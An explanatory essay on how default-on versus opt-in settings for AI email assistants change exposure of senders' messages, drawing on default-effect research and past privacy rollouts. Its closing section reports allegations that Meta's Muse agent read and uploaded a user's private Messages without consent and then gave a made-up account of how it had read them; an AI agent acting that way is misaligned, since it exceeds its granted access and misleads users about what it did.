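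The individual results vary far more than chance would explain. Of the 58, 46 show a clear effect in the expected direction, ten show none, and two show the reverse. White and colleagues describe one reversal, in which 75% of parents accepted a vaccine for their sons when they had to opt in, but only 52% did when they had to opt out. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same default experiment produced effects from about 0.2 to 0.9 across 11 groups of participants.

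Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger default effects for consumer products than for environmental choices, and they suspect this is because people hold weaker preferences about products. If so, the effect for email summaries is probably near the top of the range for most users, who have no settled opinion about them. A lawyer or a journalist with confidential correspondence may care enough to change the setting, whatever the default is.

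### Effort, endorsement and endowment

There are three common explanations for why people stay with a default. Changing it takes effort. People may also take it as a recommendation from whoever set it (endorsement). And they may feel that they already own the default option, so giving it up counts as a loss (endowment).

To compare endorsement, endowment and effort, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design would trigger each one. Defaults had larger effects in studies rated higher for endorsement and endowment, but not in those rated higher for effort. The ratings were rough, and hardly any of the experiments made switching difficult, though governments and companies sometimes do. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

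Effort should therefore matter much more when an assistant's setting is in a menu than it did in these experiments, where the alternative was usually on the same page. To turn off the summaries, Ben has to suspect that a setting exists, find it, and work out that "smart features" includes them. He also has to accept losing the other tools that the same switch controls.

Endorsement probably matters less, because Ben can't treat a default he has never seen as a recommendation. It could matter on a set-up screen, where a ticked box suggests that Google thinks the feature is good for him. But defaults have less effect when people distrust whoever chose them, so a user who believes that Google wants his data may see the tick as a reason to remove it.

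The endowment effect will depend on how long someone has had the assistant. Ben used Gmail for years without summaries, so one appearing above his mail may seem like an intrusion on an inbox that was fine before. A person who opens an account today has never seen Gmail without them. If endowment matters here, opposition should be strongest just after a launch and weaken as people get used to the feature and new users arrive.

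Defaults also have more effect when people decide quickly, as White and colleagues found in four experiments on charitable giving. In one, people decided whether to donate ten cents they had just earned. In others, some participants had two seconds to decide. The default made little or no difference when people had longer, and the effect of haste appeared even among people who did not know their time was limited. Someone setting up a new phone usually wants to start using it, so people should be more likely to keep a default on a set-up screen than the same default on a page they sought out because they were worried.

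### Turning an effect size into a share of users

A figure in standard deviations does not tell us how many people would have an assistant switched on. A common conversion turns *d* into an odds ratio:

odds ratio = exp(*d*π/√3)

For *d* = 0.68, the odds ratio is about 3.4. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of users would switch an assistant on under opt-in, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.4 gives odds of about 0.86 under default-on, which means 0.86/1.86, or 46%, of users would have the assistant on. The conversion assumes that people's willingness to use the assistant follows a particular bell-shaped curve and that the default shifts everyone by the same amount.

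Jachimowicz and colleagues converted percentages into *d* with a different formula, based on the arcsine function. Inverting that formula gives higher shares.

| Share with the assistant on under opt-in | Predicted under default-on, odds ratio | Predicted under default-on, arcsine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 29% |
| 20% | 46% | 52% |
| 50% | 77% | 81% |

The methods roughly agree when half the users would opt in anyway, but when only 5% would, one prediction is almost double the other. This is a problem because a new feature that few people look for would start near the bottom of the table. Neither method easily produces the 90% used earlier to illustrate a default-on feature that few people switch off, because between 62% and 72% of users would have had to opt in on their own.

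### When people never see the choice

A real rollout can pass 90% much more easily than the table implies, because everyone in an experiment sees the question, while many users of an email service may never see the setting. Suppose a share *s* of users see it. Among them, a share *a* turn the assistant on when it is off by default, and a share *b* keep it on when it is on by default. Under opt-in, the share of all users with the assistant on is *s* × *a*. Under default-on, it is 1 − *s* × (1 − *b*), because everyone who never sees the setting also has the assistant on.

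Taking 20% for *a* and 46% for *b*, as in the middle row above:

| Users who see the setting | On under opt-in | On under default-on |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 46% |
| 50% | 10% | 73% |
| 10% | 2% | 95% |

A message from Ana to one friend is 2.3 times as likely to reach an assistant under default-on as under default-off if every user sees the setting, and about 47 times as likely if only one in ten does. In the second case, default-on leaves 95% of users with the assistant on. Fewer than five of those percentage points are people who saw the setting and kept it. The other 90 are people who never made a decision, so the provider's usage figures may be a poor measure of the feature's popularity.

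The values of *s* here are invented, and counts from past rollouts would give better estimates. Outside the laboratory, defaults have sometimes coincided with gaps well above the 27-point average. In the early 1990s, drivers in New Jersey had a limited right to sue after an accident unless they paid for more, while drivers in Pennsylvania had the full right unless they gave it up for a lower premium. As Chandrashekar and colleagues recount, 20% of the New Jersey drivers bought the full right and 75% of the Pennsylvania drivers kept it. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) cites a gap of nearly 60 points in donor registration between European countries with opt-out and opt-in laws. States and countries differ in other ways too, so the default may not explain all of either gap.

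An opt-out country's total also counts everyone who has not objected, including people who have never thought about it. Something similar happened with early email marketing. Johnson and colleagues mention a survey from around 2000 in which 69% of American internet users did not know how they had ended up on email lists.

### How much is publication bias?

Mertens and colleagues reviewed more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. They put the average effect at *d* = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had the largest effect of the nine techniques they compared, at 0.62. Journals tend to prefer striking results, so an average of published experiments may be too high, and researchers have argued over this since the review appeared.

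Their own checks showed that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that small studies finding little or no effect are missing. The overall average fell to 0.31 when they assumed moderate publication bias and almost to zero when they assumed severe bias, though they thought the data only partly supported the severe assumption.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought the bias was severe. They reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of how bias might arise, and got an overall effect of 0.04. Their title is more sweeping than their results, at least for defaults. They give no separate figure for defaults, which they group with other "structure" interventions, including changes to the range of options and the effort each one takes. For that group the corrected average was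 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and the evidence for and against any average effect was almost even. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the average rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. They found much stronger evidence against an effect from nudges that give people information or help them stick to their intentions.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found average effects close to zero with three correction methods, but named defaults as an exception. They based that exception on the review by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it is not independent support. Jachimowicz and colleagues did test for publication bias and found, oddly, that the missing studies seemed to be ones with large effects. Adding estimates for eight missing studies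 raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. Such tests are unreliable when results vary as much as these do, and Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about this one.

The correction methods have problems too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published effects are positive, and that the models reach an average near zero by assuming true effects form a symmetrical curve. The curve is symmetrical only if researchers left a large number of negative effects unpublished. The same data would also fit a mix of few negative effects, many small positive ones and some large ones, which would put the average well above zero. A separate analysis of the positive results alone gave an estimate of 0.37.

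The lopsided pattern seems more likely for defaults. Preselecting an option sometimes makes people less likely to choose it, as happened with the vaccine, but it probably has the opposite effect more often. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected more broadly to averaging the effects of different nudges, and an average that includes cafeteria portions and tax letters is a poor guide to the effect of an email setting.

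Government trials are another reason to expect smaller effects than the academic literature suggests. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos collected 126 trials, including every trial, published or not, from the two largest nudge units in the United States. Szaszi and colleagues report in their 2025 review that these interventions changed the targeted behaviour by 8% on average, compared with 33.4% in a set of academic trials. If the effect of defaults shrank in the same proportion, the 27-point gap would fall to between six and seven points.

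However, there is no good reason to apply that discount directly, because both averages mix different techniques. Only 7% of the studies that DellaVigna and Linos analysed would have met the entry rules of Mertens and colleagues, who excluded trials that combined several techniques. The pension result also came from real employees deciding about their own pay. A safer reason for caution is that nudge studies have an average effect of 0.23 when researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.

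This dispute matters a great deal for a choice that everybody sees. If 20% would opt in, an effect of 0.68 predicts that 46% will have the assistant on when that is the default, while 0.23 predicts 27% and 0.12 predicts 24%. If only one user in ten sees the setting, the predicted share with the assistant on is 95% with the largest of these effects and 92% with the smallest, so the dispute hardly matters. The share would still be 92% if defaults had no psychological effect, because the assistant stays on for the nine in ten users who never see the setting.

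### Defaults that companies persuade people to leave

An off-by-default setting keeps Ana's messages away from Ben's assistant only while nobody pushes him to change it. In 2013 the American legal scholar Lauren Willis described defaults as "slippery" when firms can persuade people to leave them, and White and colleagues cite her work as a case where defaults failed to have the intended effect on financial decisions. Companies that make AI assistants generally want people to use them, so they have an interest in keeping a default-on assistant on and in persuading people to turn on an opt-in one.

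The simplest way for a company to get more users to turn on an assistant is to ask them. If 10% of users find an opt-in setting by themselves and a fifth of those turn it on, 2% have the assistant. A full-screen prompt that reaches everyone would raise that to 20% without changing anybody's opinion of the assistant. If the company kept asking and each prompt persuaded a fifth of the remaining users, five prompts would bring the total to 67%. In practice it would be lower, since people who have refused once are more likely to refuse again, but repeated prompts still favour the company because it can ask again after every refusal, while an acceptance can last for years.

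The company also chooses how the question is worded. In the replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues, changing the wording of one question shifted agreement by 63 points, while changing its default shifted agreement by less than one. A prompt offering to "catch you up on long threads" will get a different response from one offering to "let Gemini read messages from your contacts", though both could describe the same feature. The second would at least remind Ben that other people are involved.

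A fair prompt is still better for Ben than a hidden setting that starts on, because he gets to decide, but Ana may be no better off. If persistent prompting raises uptake of an opt-in assistant to 67%, her exposure when she writes to one friend is closer to that of a default-on service than to the 2% that "opt-in" might suggest.

### The people the experiments do not count

Jachimowicz and colleagues define the effect of a default as the difference between people's own choices under opt-out and under opt-in. They found no clear difference in this effect between choices that mainly benefit the chooser and choices that mainly benefit other people. If that holds for assistants, reminding Ben that his friends are affected may not make him much less likely to keep the default. But even for choices that benefit others, the comparison covers only what the chooser decided, not how the others fared.

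Organ donation is unusual because researchers can trace a default's effects on other people. Johnson and Goldstein also compared actual donations from 1991 to 2001 and estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out laws, against 14.1 under opt-in. The increase, about 16%, is much smaller than the gap in registrations because families can object, doctors may hesitate and organs have to match a recipient.

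Few comparable steps lie between Ben's setting and the exposure of Ana's email, so exposure rises almost directly with the number of users who have automatic summaries on. How that exposure affects her is a separate question. To answer it, researchers would have to vary the setting for recipients at random, then study whether senders knew an assistant was reading, whether they would have objected, and whether they wrote differently once they found out.

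## How many people opted out of past rollouts

The shares used so far were invented, but real figures exist for services that have changed a default or asked large numbers of people for permission. Google's own count of accounts with smart features on would be the best guide to Gemini. The rates below come from health records, phone tracking and cookie banners, where people were mostly deciding about their own data and nobody was in Ana's position.

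### Health records in Australia and England

My Health Record, a national online summary of each Australian's health information, began in 2012 as an opt-in system. Only 24% of Australians had joined by August 2018, according to evidence the Australian Medical Association gave to a federal parliamentary committee. By then the government had decided to create a record for everyone who did not opt out. The opt-out period began on 16 July 2018, and the government extended the deadline twice, to 31 January 2019. The national audit office, ANAO, puts the final opt-out rate at 9.9%. iTnews' *Millions opt-out of My Health Record* gives the count as 2,517,921 of the 25,459,544 people eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

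The agency running the system told people about it through clinics and brochures in Medicare letters, and added national television advertising after the second extension. In remote areas, people could pick up an opt-out form at the post office. In surveys for the agency, the share of people who knew they could opt out rose from 16.5% in June 2018 to 69.2% by February 2019. Refusals grew as more people found out. Healthcare IT News' *One in ten Australians opt out of the My Health Record system* reports about 900,000 refusals by 9 September, or 3%, so well over half of the eventual refusals came later.

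Participation therefore rose by 66 points, from 24% to 90%, compared with an average of 27 points in the experiments on defaults. The 24% may include people in two regions where the government tried out the opt-out system in 2016. If so, the real opt-in share was even lower. On the other hand, the six years of opt-in received much less publicity than the six months of opt-out.

English patients first had a similar choice in 2014, over a planned national database called care.data. They could object by handing a paper form to their family doctor's practice, and one form covered a whole family, according to the campaign group medConfidential. HSCIC (2016), the NHS body that would have shared the data, had counted objections from 2.2% of more than 56 million patients by April 2016.

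A larger wave of opt-outs came after 12 May 2021, when the government announced a plan to collect family doctors' records in a central database. Campaigners urged people to use the national data opt-out, which stops the NHS using a patient's confidential data for most research and planning. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June, around a deadline of 23 June. The share of patients registered with a practice in England who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97%, and reached 5.39% by November. Rates ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham, with no clear link to poverty.

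Opting out took more work than it had in 2014. According to medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026), each person over 13 had to opt out online, while parents had to post a paper form for younger children. A third form, sent to the doctor's practice, covered a different opt-out.

Since then the rate has hardly moved. It was 5.62% at the end of May 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, reports a letter from the health innovation minister, James Frith, that put the latest increase at about 60,000 people in four months. Palantir is the American company involved in the NHS's Federated Data Platform. The increase is only about 0.1% of England's population, though it is three times the spike of 20,000 that followed the platform's announcement in 2023. (Frith's letter also put the rate before the 2021 wave at below 1%,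 which does not fit the published NHS counts that Tazare and colleagues used.)

In both countries, people opted out in bursts, when news coverage or a deadline reminded them that they could. If a setting changes without news coverage or a deadline, far fewer people may opt out.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Before April 2021, companies could track iPhone users across apps unless the user found a setting and turned tracking off. Apple then required every app to ask first. The prompt offers two choices, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track", and an app that never asks cannot use Apple's advertising identifier.

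*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) measured the change with records from an advertising platform that handles billions of ads. In the United States, the share of ads offered on trackable Apple devices fell from 73% to 18%. In the 18 other countries studied, the share fell by 24 to 59 percentage points. On Android phones, where nothing comparable had changed, it stayed near 94%.

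The 18% is easy to misread as the share of people who said yes. Kraft and colleagues break down the figure for 31 March 2022. Children, whom apps may not track, made up 7% of users. Among the adults, 46% had told their phones to refuse every app, and apps had asked 93% of the rest. Of those asked, 36% agreed. Multiplying the steps gives

0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36 ≈ 17%.

So the same data can support a headline figure of 17% or 36%. Both figures also count ads rather than people, which gives heavy phone users more weight.

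The industry's early estimates differed even more. *ATT Opt-In Rates*, which Bauer wrote while working at the app-measurement company Branch, sorted the 2021 numbers by what each one measured.

| What the rate counts | Estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Users active in any app, whether or not the app had asked | 4–13% |
| Users who chose "Allow" when an app asked | about 37% |
| Ads shown on devices that allowed tracking | 15–30% |

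The lowest opt-in estimates partly reflect how Apple reports refusals. If someone turns off tracking requests for the whole phone, every app on it records a refusal, including apps that never planned to ask. Balasubramanian explains in *App Tracking Transparency Opt-In Rate* that the analytics company Flurry counted a person once for each app, so someone who allowed one app and refused another appeared as two users. Flurry's opt-in rate left out anyone who had not yet made a choice.

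Despite these differences, a little over a third of people shown the prompt seem to have agreed all along, on average. The marketing news site PPC Land describes a climb from 11–15% at launch to 38% in early 2026, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 38% comes from Adjust, another measurement company, whose average covers only users who saw the prompt, and the comparable figure in 2021 was already about 37%. Adjust's series rose only from 34.5% in mid-2024 to 35% a year later. IT Brief UK reports higher rates for France, at just under 51%, and Germany, at 47%.

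Wording also affects how many people agree. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 British and American adults either the prompt Apple requires of other companies or the one it uses for personalised ads in its own apps. Agreement was 12.4 points lower with the prompt for other companies, which asks about being "tracked". A company inviting people to try its own AI assistant would presumably use friendlier wording than Apple requires of other companies.

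### Cookie banners

Results vary more for cookie banners, because researchers can change the design and watch what visitors do. Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran experiments on a German shopping website with 82,890 visitors. One banner had a tick box for each category of cookies. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 84% accepted when the boxes were already ticked and 0.16% accepted when they were empty. In records of about 3 million decisions on 2,000 sites from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to websites, acceptance was 98.8% with ticked boxes and 5.6% with empty ones.

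That is a far larger effect than any experiment on organ donation or pensions found. However, the ticked version also took less effort to accept. Visitors could accept everything with one click, but had to tick each box first if the boxes were empty. Most visitors ignored the banner, and even with ticked boxes only about 30% on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything.

When the choice takes the same effort either way, many more people say yes. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, paid Americans to install a browser extension that replaced websites' cookie banners with its own and applied their choices where it could. When the buttons for accepting, refusing and customising were all visible, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time in a week of ordinary browsing and 65% of the time on websites the researchers told them to visit. Nouwens and colleagues tested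 eight designs on 40 Americans in 2020. Kraft and colleagues report the results of that study as 55% agreement overall and 77% when the banner had no button for refusing at once.

The opt-in rate can be 0.2% when users have to look for the boxes, or 61% when they only have to answer a question. For an AI assistant, the first case is like a setting in a menu, and the second is like a screen that appears when the user opens the app.

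### Why people leave a setting alone

A provider can count the accounts where its assistant is on, but can't tell from that number why it is on. Someone whose assistant is still on may not know there is a choice, may have tried to refuse and failed, may not care, or may like the feature.

Many people do not know they can opt out. Nearly a third of Australians were still unaware that they could opt out of My Health Record after an average of 38 opportunities each to see or hear about it. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,279 British adults, in which 36% did not know they could opt out of sharing their health data and another 21% were unsure. Utz and colleagues asked 49 website visitors why they had not clicked a cookie banner. Twenty had not seen it, nine thought clicking would make no difference, and only six did not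 care what the site collected, though the group was tiny and self-selected.

It may be even more common for people to think they have opted out when they haven't. In the same British survey, 27% thought they had opted out, nearly five times the official rate. The survey covered adults across the UK, while the official count covers patients of all ages in England, and some people may have been thinking of a different form. Even so, if everyone who had opted out remembered doing so, about four in five of those who thought they had opted out were mistaken.

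Some patients who opted out chose the wrong type of opt-out. In the 2021 wave, the number of national opt-outs more than doubled, but the number of opt-outs that stop records leaving the doctor's practice rose by only about a quarter. medConfidential, which campaigns for patients' right to refuse, blames NHS England for directing people only to the national opt-out.

Others filled in the right form, but the NHS did not act on it. Digital Health's *Delay to 700,000 patient opt-outs* (2015) reports that HSCIC told Parliament it lacked the "resources or processes" to deal with 700,000 objections to care.data. The real number was almost double, and the NHS started honouring the objections two years after it first offered patients the choice, according to Pulse, a magazine for doctors. NHS Digital, HSCIC's successor, later disclosed that a coding error in one supplier's software had kept about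 150,000 further opt-outs from reaching it.

Farronato and colleagues found that 52.2% of their participants believed closing a cookie banner meant refusing cookies, when most American websites treat it as acceptance. Similarly, if Ben minimises a Gemini summary and never sees it again, he may well mistakenly think he has turned the feature off.

Some rough arithmetic shows how little an opt-out rate reveals about approval. To opt out, a person has to know about the choice, object, and succeed in refusing, so

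opt-out rate = share who know × share of those who object × share of objectors who succeed.

In Australia the rate was 9.9% and 69.2% knew, which leaves 14.3% for the last two steps together. If every objector succeeded, 14% of the people who knew about the choice objected. If only half succeeded, 29% did. And if awareness had stayed at the 16.5% of June 2018, the same attitudes would have produced an opt-out rate of about 2.4%, which an official could have presented as overwhelming public support. (The calculation treats the people who heard early as no more opposed than everyone else, which may be wrong.)

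### The case that most people are content

Some people who do nothing would accept if asked. Most participants in Farronato and colleagues' study accepted cookies when refusing was just as easy, even though cookies are not popular. A tool that summarizes a forty-message thread offers its user a more obvious benefit, so a larger share of people could well accept it.

People who opt out don't always dislike what they are refusing. In the British survey, 42% of people who said they had opted out supported using patient data to develop digital tools, compared with 35% of all respondents. Among people comfortable with the use of their own data, 41% said they had opted out. Understanding Patient Data interprets this as caution and a wish for control rather than opposition.

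Surveys can also exaggerate how many people would opt out. medConfidential says that close to half the public would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the NHS's rules, and an NHS Digital survey found that 37% had opted out or were likely to. The actual rate is under 6%. Campaigners can blame the paperwork for that gap, but telling an interviewer "I would opt out" also takes no effort, and some of these people would not opt out even if it took one click.

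Farronato and colleagues make an economic case for default-on settings. They used people's choices, and the time those choices took, to estimate what different banner rules were worth to users. The most valuable banner showed every option plainly and treated closing it as acceptance. It was worth about $0.60 per person per week more than current American practice, and slightly more than the European approach, where closing the banner means refusing.

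This would be a decent argument for switching Ben's assistant on if only his interests mattered, but another finding in the same work weakens it. Participants spent about seven seconds on each banner and visited 53 different sites in a typical week, so letting them choose once for their whole browser was worth another $3.70 a week. Gmail could also ask Ben just once, so a default would save him only a few seconds in total. The remaining case for default-on depends on how many people would skip the question and later wish they had said yes.

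Farronato and colleagues also state that they leave out how one person's choice affects others. Their numbers can therefore support the claim that Ben is happy with the setting, but they don't measure Ana's losses. The same limit applies to the figures for people who accept cookies (61%) and people who allow tracking (about a third).

### A forecast of exposure

These rates can be used to estimate how much a default-on setting would change Ana's exposure. The forecast assumes that the assistant reads mail automatically, that it is available to everyone she writes to, and that the recipients' settings are independent of one another. Its weakest assumption is that people would treat an email assistant roughly as they have treated health records, tracking and cookies.

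As a central case, suppose 90% of users have the assistant on when that is the default, as in Australia, and 15% when they must opt in. The 15% assumes that the provider asks two in five users and that 38% of them agree, as with Apple's prompt. An assistant is then six times as likely to read a message to one person under default-on as under opt-in. If the message goes to ten people, at least one assistant will almost certainly read it under default-on, compared with about an 80% chance under opt-in (1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80). The average number of assistants reading it would still be six times as high under default-on, at 9 compared with 1.5.

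The next table varies both inputs. The default-on rates are 79%, the share of adult American iPhone users who had left tracking on before Apple's change (weighted by the ads they saw), 90% from Australia, and 94% from the English NHS. The three middle columns show the factor by which default-on multiplies the chance of exposure in a message to one person.

| Share on under opt-in | Source of the opt-in rate | If 79% stay on | If 90% stay on | If 94% stay on | Chance that a message to ten people meets an assistant under opt-in |
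|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | Cookiebot, empty boxes | 14 | 16 | 17 | 44% |
| 15% | Central case | 5.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 80% |
| 24% | Australian records under opt-in | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 94% |
| 38% | Apple's prompt, early 2026 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 99% |
| 61% | Cookie banner with equal options | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | nearly 100% |

Under default-on, a message to ten people is nearly certain to meet an assistant in every version.

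For email, it seems likelier that 90% or more of users would stay in than 79%. Australia's 10% refusal rate followed months of news coverage, a firm deadline and a national advertising campaign, and a new switch in Gmail's settings gets none of these. At Australia's initial level of awareness, about 98% would have stayed in. The iPhone figure makes the email estimate less certain, since roughly a fifth of users found a tracking setting that no prompt had shown them.

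The opt-in share is harder to guess. A provider that wants people to use its assistant will probably ask them to turn it on, so 5.6% looks too low except for a setting left in a menu. If the provider asks honestly, 15% to 38% is a reasonable range. At those rates, default-on makes exposure in a one-to-one message about two and a half to six times as likely as under opt-in. Repeated prompts or a reward for agreeing would lower that multiple.

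If Google switched Gemini's summaries off for everyone and left people to find the setting, Ana's chance of exposure when writing to one friend might fall from 90% to about 6%. If Google also showed every user a full-screen invitation to turn summaries on, her chance might fall only to 38%, or to 61% if people accepted summaries as readily as cookies.

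## Past rollouts that exposed people who had no say

Before AI assistants, several products let one person's setting expose other people's data, and some of those cases reached regulators or courts. One of the earliest involved Gmail.

### Google Buzz

Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail, on 9 February 2010. Buzz automatically made new users follow the people they emailed and chatted with most, so that their pages would not start empty. By default, it also showed those people on the user's public profile. Strangers could then see whom a user contacted most, which no single email would have revealed.

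The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, said in its 2011 complaint against Google that thousands of users had complained. They worried about exposing contacts who included ex-spouses, patients, students, employers and competitors. A patient could do little to keep herself off her therapist's list. Gmail had offered its users a button labelled "Nah, go to my inbox", but the FTC alleged that people who pressed it could still have followers and appear on those followers' public profiles.

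Google replaced automatic following with suggestions four days after launching Buzz, and closed the service in late 2011. Its settlement with the FTC included no fine, but required a privacy programme and independent audits for 20 years. Google also paid $8.5 million to settle a class action by Gmail users. After legal fees and small awards to the people who brought the case, the money went to organisations working on internet privacy. Google emailed its users that they could not claim any of it.

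### Facebook's friends permission and Cambridge Analytica

Until the mid-2010s, a Facebook user who installed an outside app could give it information about her friends as well as herself. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, collected data this way through a personality quiz. He passed data from the quiz to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients later included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The friends' data included their names, birthdays, locations and the pages they had liked.

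Facebook said in 2018 that about 270,000 people had installed Kogan's quiz app and that Cambridge Analytica might have received data on up to 87 million people. At that maximum, 322 people were exposed for each person who installed the app, and about 99.7% of those exposed had never used it. Facebook gave a maximum because it did not know exactly what data Kogan had passed on. Cambridge Analytica said it had licensed data on no more than 30 million people, which would be 111 for each installation.

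Friends did have a setting that limited what other people's apps could see. It allowed sharing by default, and the FTC later complained that Facebook had kept it separate from the main privacy settings. To use it, a person first had to realise that her friends' apps were a risk to her. Ana has less control, because no Gmail setting lets her limit what Ben's assistant reads.

Facebook announced in April 2014, four years before the scandal, that it would end the permission, saying that people were often surprised when a friend shared their information with an app. Existing apps kept their access for another year, and the FTC alleged that some favoured developers kept it for longer. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, which went to the US Treasury. The FTC also required Kogan and the former chief executive of Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, including the friends' data.

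Some friends of people who had installed the quiz eventually became eligible for payments. A $725 million class settlement covered anyone in the United States who had used Facebook between 2007 and 2022, whether or not they had installed the quiz, and paid about $30 per claim on average. In December 2024, Australia's privacy regulator agreed to a A$50 million payment scheme with Meta, Facebook's parent company, for people who had installed the quiz and their friends. Almost everyone the scheme was meant for was a third party, since only 53 people in Australia had installed the quiz, while about 311,000 others may have been exposed, many of them through friends abroad.

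Litigation continued into September 2026, when New Mexico jurors found that Facebook had made deceptive statements affecting the state's entire population of more than two million (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*, puts the number of violations at 43,899,720. The state requested the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, which would total about $219 billion. The jury left the amount to the judge, and Meta disputes the verdict. Any civil penalty would go to the state, not to the people whose profiles Kogan collected.

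### LinkedIn's Add Connections

LinkedIn let members import the address book from an outside email account and invite everyone in it. If someone did not respond, LinkedIn sent up to two reminders in the member's name. Many recipients had no LinkedIn account and had given their address only to the member. They could ignore the emails or unsubscribe, but only after LinkedIn had their address.

LinkedIn members sued the company in 2013. In 2014 Judge Lucy Koh ruled in *Perkins v. LinkedIn* that they had agreed to the import and the first invitation, but she let them pursue a claim over the reminders. She described the injury as harm to members' reputations, because contacts might think the members were spamming them or couldn't take a hint. LinkedIn settled for $13 million, clarified its wording and gave members a way to stop the reminders. Only members who had used Add Connections could claim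 money from the settlement, so people who had merely received the emails got nothing.

In a separate case, a non-user's complaint did lead to a remedy for non-users. Ireland's data protection regulator reported in 2018 that LinkedIn had used about 18 million non-members' email addresses to target them with ads on Facebook. LinkedIn stopped after the regulator acted on the complaint. A follow-up audit found that LinkedIn was also working out professional networks for people who had not joined, and LinkedIn agreed to stop and to delete the associated data. These people received no money, but deletion may have been more useful to them, and they did not need an account to benefit from it.

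### Slack's training opt-out

In May 2024, Slack users noticed that, according to its privacy principles, the company analysed customers' messages, files and other content to develop machine-learning models. Every workspace was included by default. To opt out, the owner of a workspace or organisation had to email Slack with a particular subject line.

The data came from anyone who wrote in the workspace, including employees and outside guests. A guest from another company could ask the workspace's owner to opt out, or write less there. Even an employee who knew about the policy and objected to it could not opt out herself. Slack treated the employer as its customer, much as Google treats mail in Ben's account as Ben's content.

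Slack replied that the models recommended channels and emoji and ranked search results, and that it did not use customer data to train the language models behind its AI assistant. It rewrote the passage to make this clearer. A model that ranks search results is much less likely than a text generator to repeat somebody's message, which makes the exposure less serious. Workspaces that opted out also kept every feature, unlike Gmail users who refuse Gemini. But training stayed on by default, and the workspace's owner still made the decision.

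### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for a new range of Windows PCs and planned to ship it turned on by default. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and lets the user search the images. A screenshot of an open email or chat in any app includes what the other person wrote. The sender would not know, and the screenshot could outlast a message she had set to disappear.

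Security researchers examined early versions and found that other software on the computer could read the database of captured text fairly easily. Britain's data protection regulator began asking questions within days. On 7 June, before the planned release, Microsoft made Recall opt-in, added encryption and required users to prove their identity before searching. It then delayed the feature, and most owners of these PCs could not get it until April 2025.

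Those changes help senders indirectly because fewer people are likely to use Recall and the screenshots are harder to steal. Microsoft says the images stay on the user's computer, which makes Recall more like Apple's notification summaries than Gmail's. But if Ben opts in, Recall still saves what Ana sends him without her consent.

In May 2025, Signal began protecting senders by blocking screenshots of its Windows 11 app by default, using a feature meant for copyrighted video. Recipients still control the setting, but senders are now protected unless a recipient turns the block off.

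### The dispute over Meta's Muse

In the case of Muse, an AI agent that Meta released in September 2026, the two sides disagree about whether the user had given permission at all. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a component called Sentinel decides whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. Meta's executives told Axios they did not want to ask about every small step, because people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking.

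Later that month Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had read the private messages on his Mac without permission. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) summarised the accusation as Muse uploading past and present messages to Meta's cloud, even after a user had told it not to. If that happened, Meta received messages from everyone in those conversations, including people who could not have checked Aten's settings.

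Meta denied the claim, saying that Muse can read Messages only if a user grants Full Disk Access, the system-wide permission that ChatGPT's plug-in also needs, and turns on a separate Messages connector (Heer, 2026, *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*). Aten said he had declined the connector and later found it enabled. He also seemed to suggest that he had granted Full Disk Access and then withdrawn it, but Heer found his account of the sequence confusing.

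Two developers tested parts of the story. Mac developer Manton Reece wrote code that tried to open the Messages database on his own computer. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) reports that macOS blocked the code without Full Disk Access, and that trying to get in through another app produced a warning Aten would have noticed. Jeff Johnson, quoted by Heer, tried to reproduce the events and concluded that if Muse did upload the database, Aten must have granted access at some point. That seems likely, but it does not explain why the connector was on if Aten had declined it. Muse's own explanation does not help, because according to Reece the agent made up a story about reading notifications.

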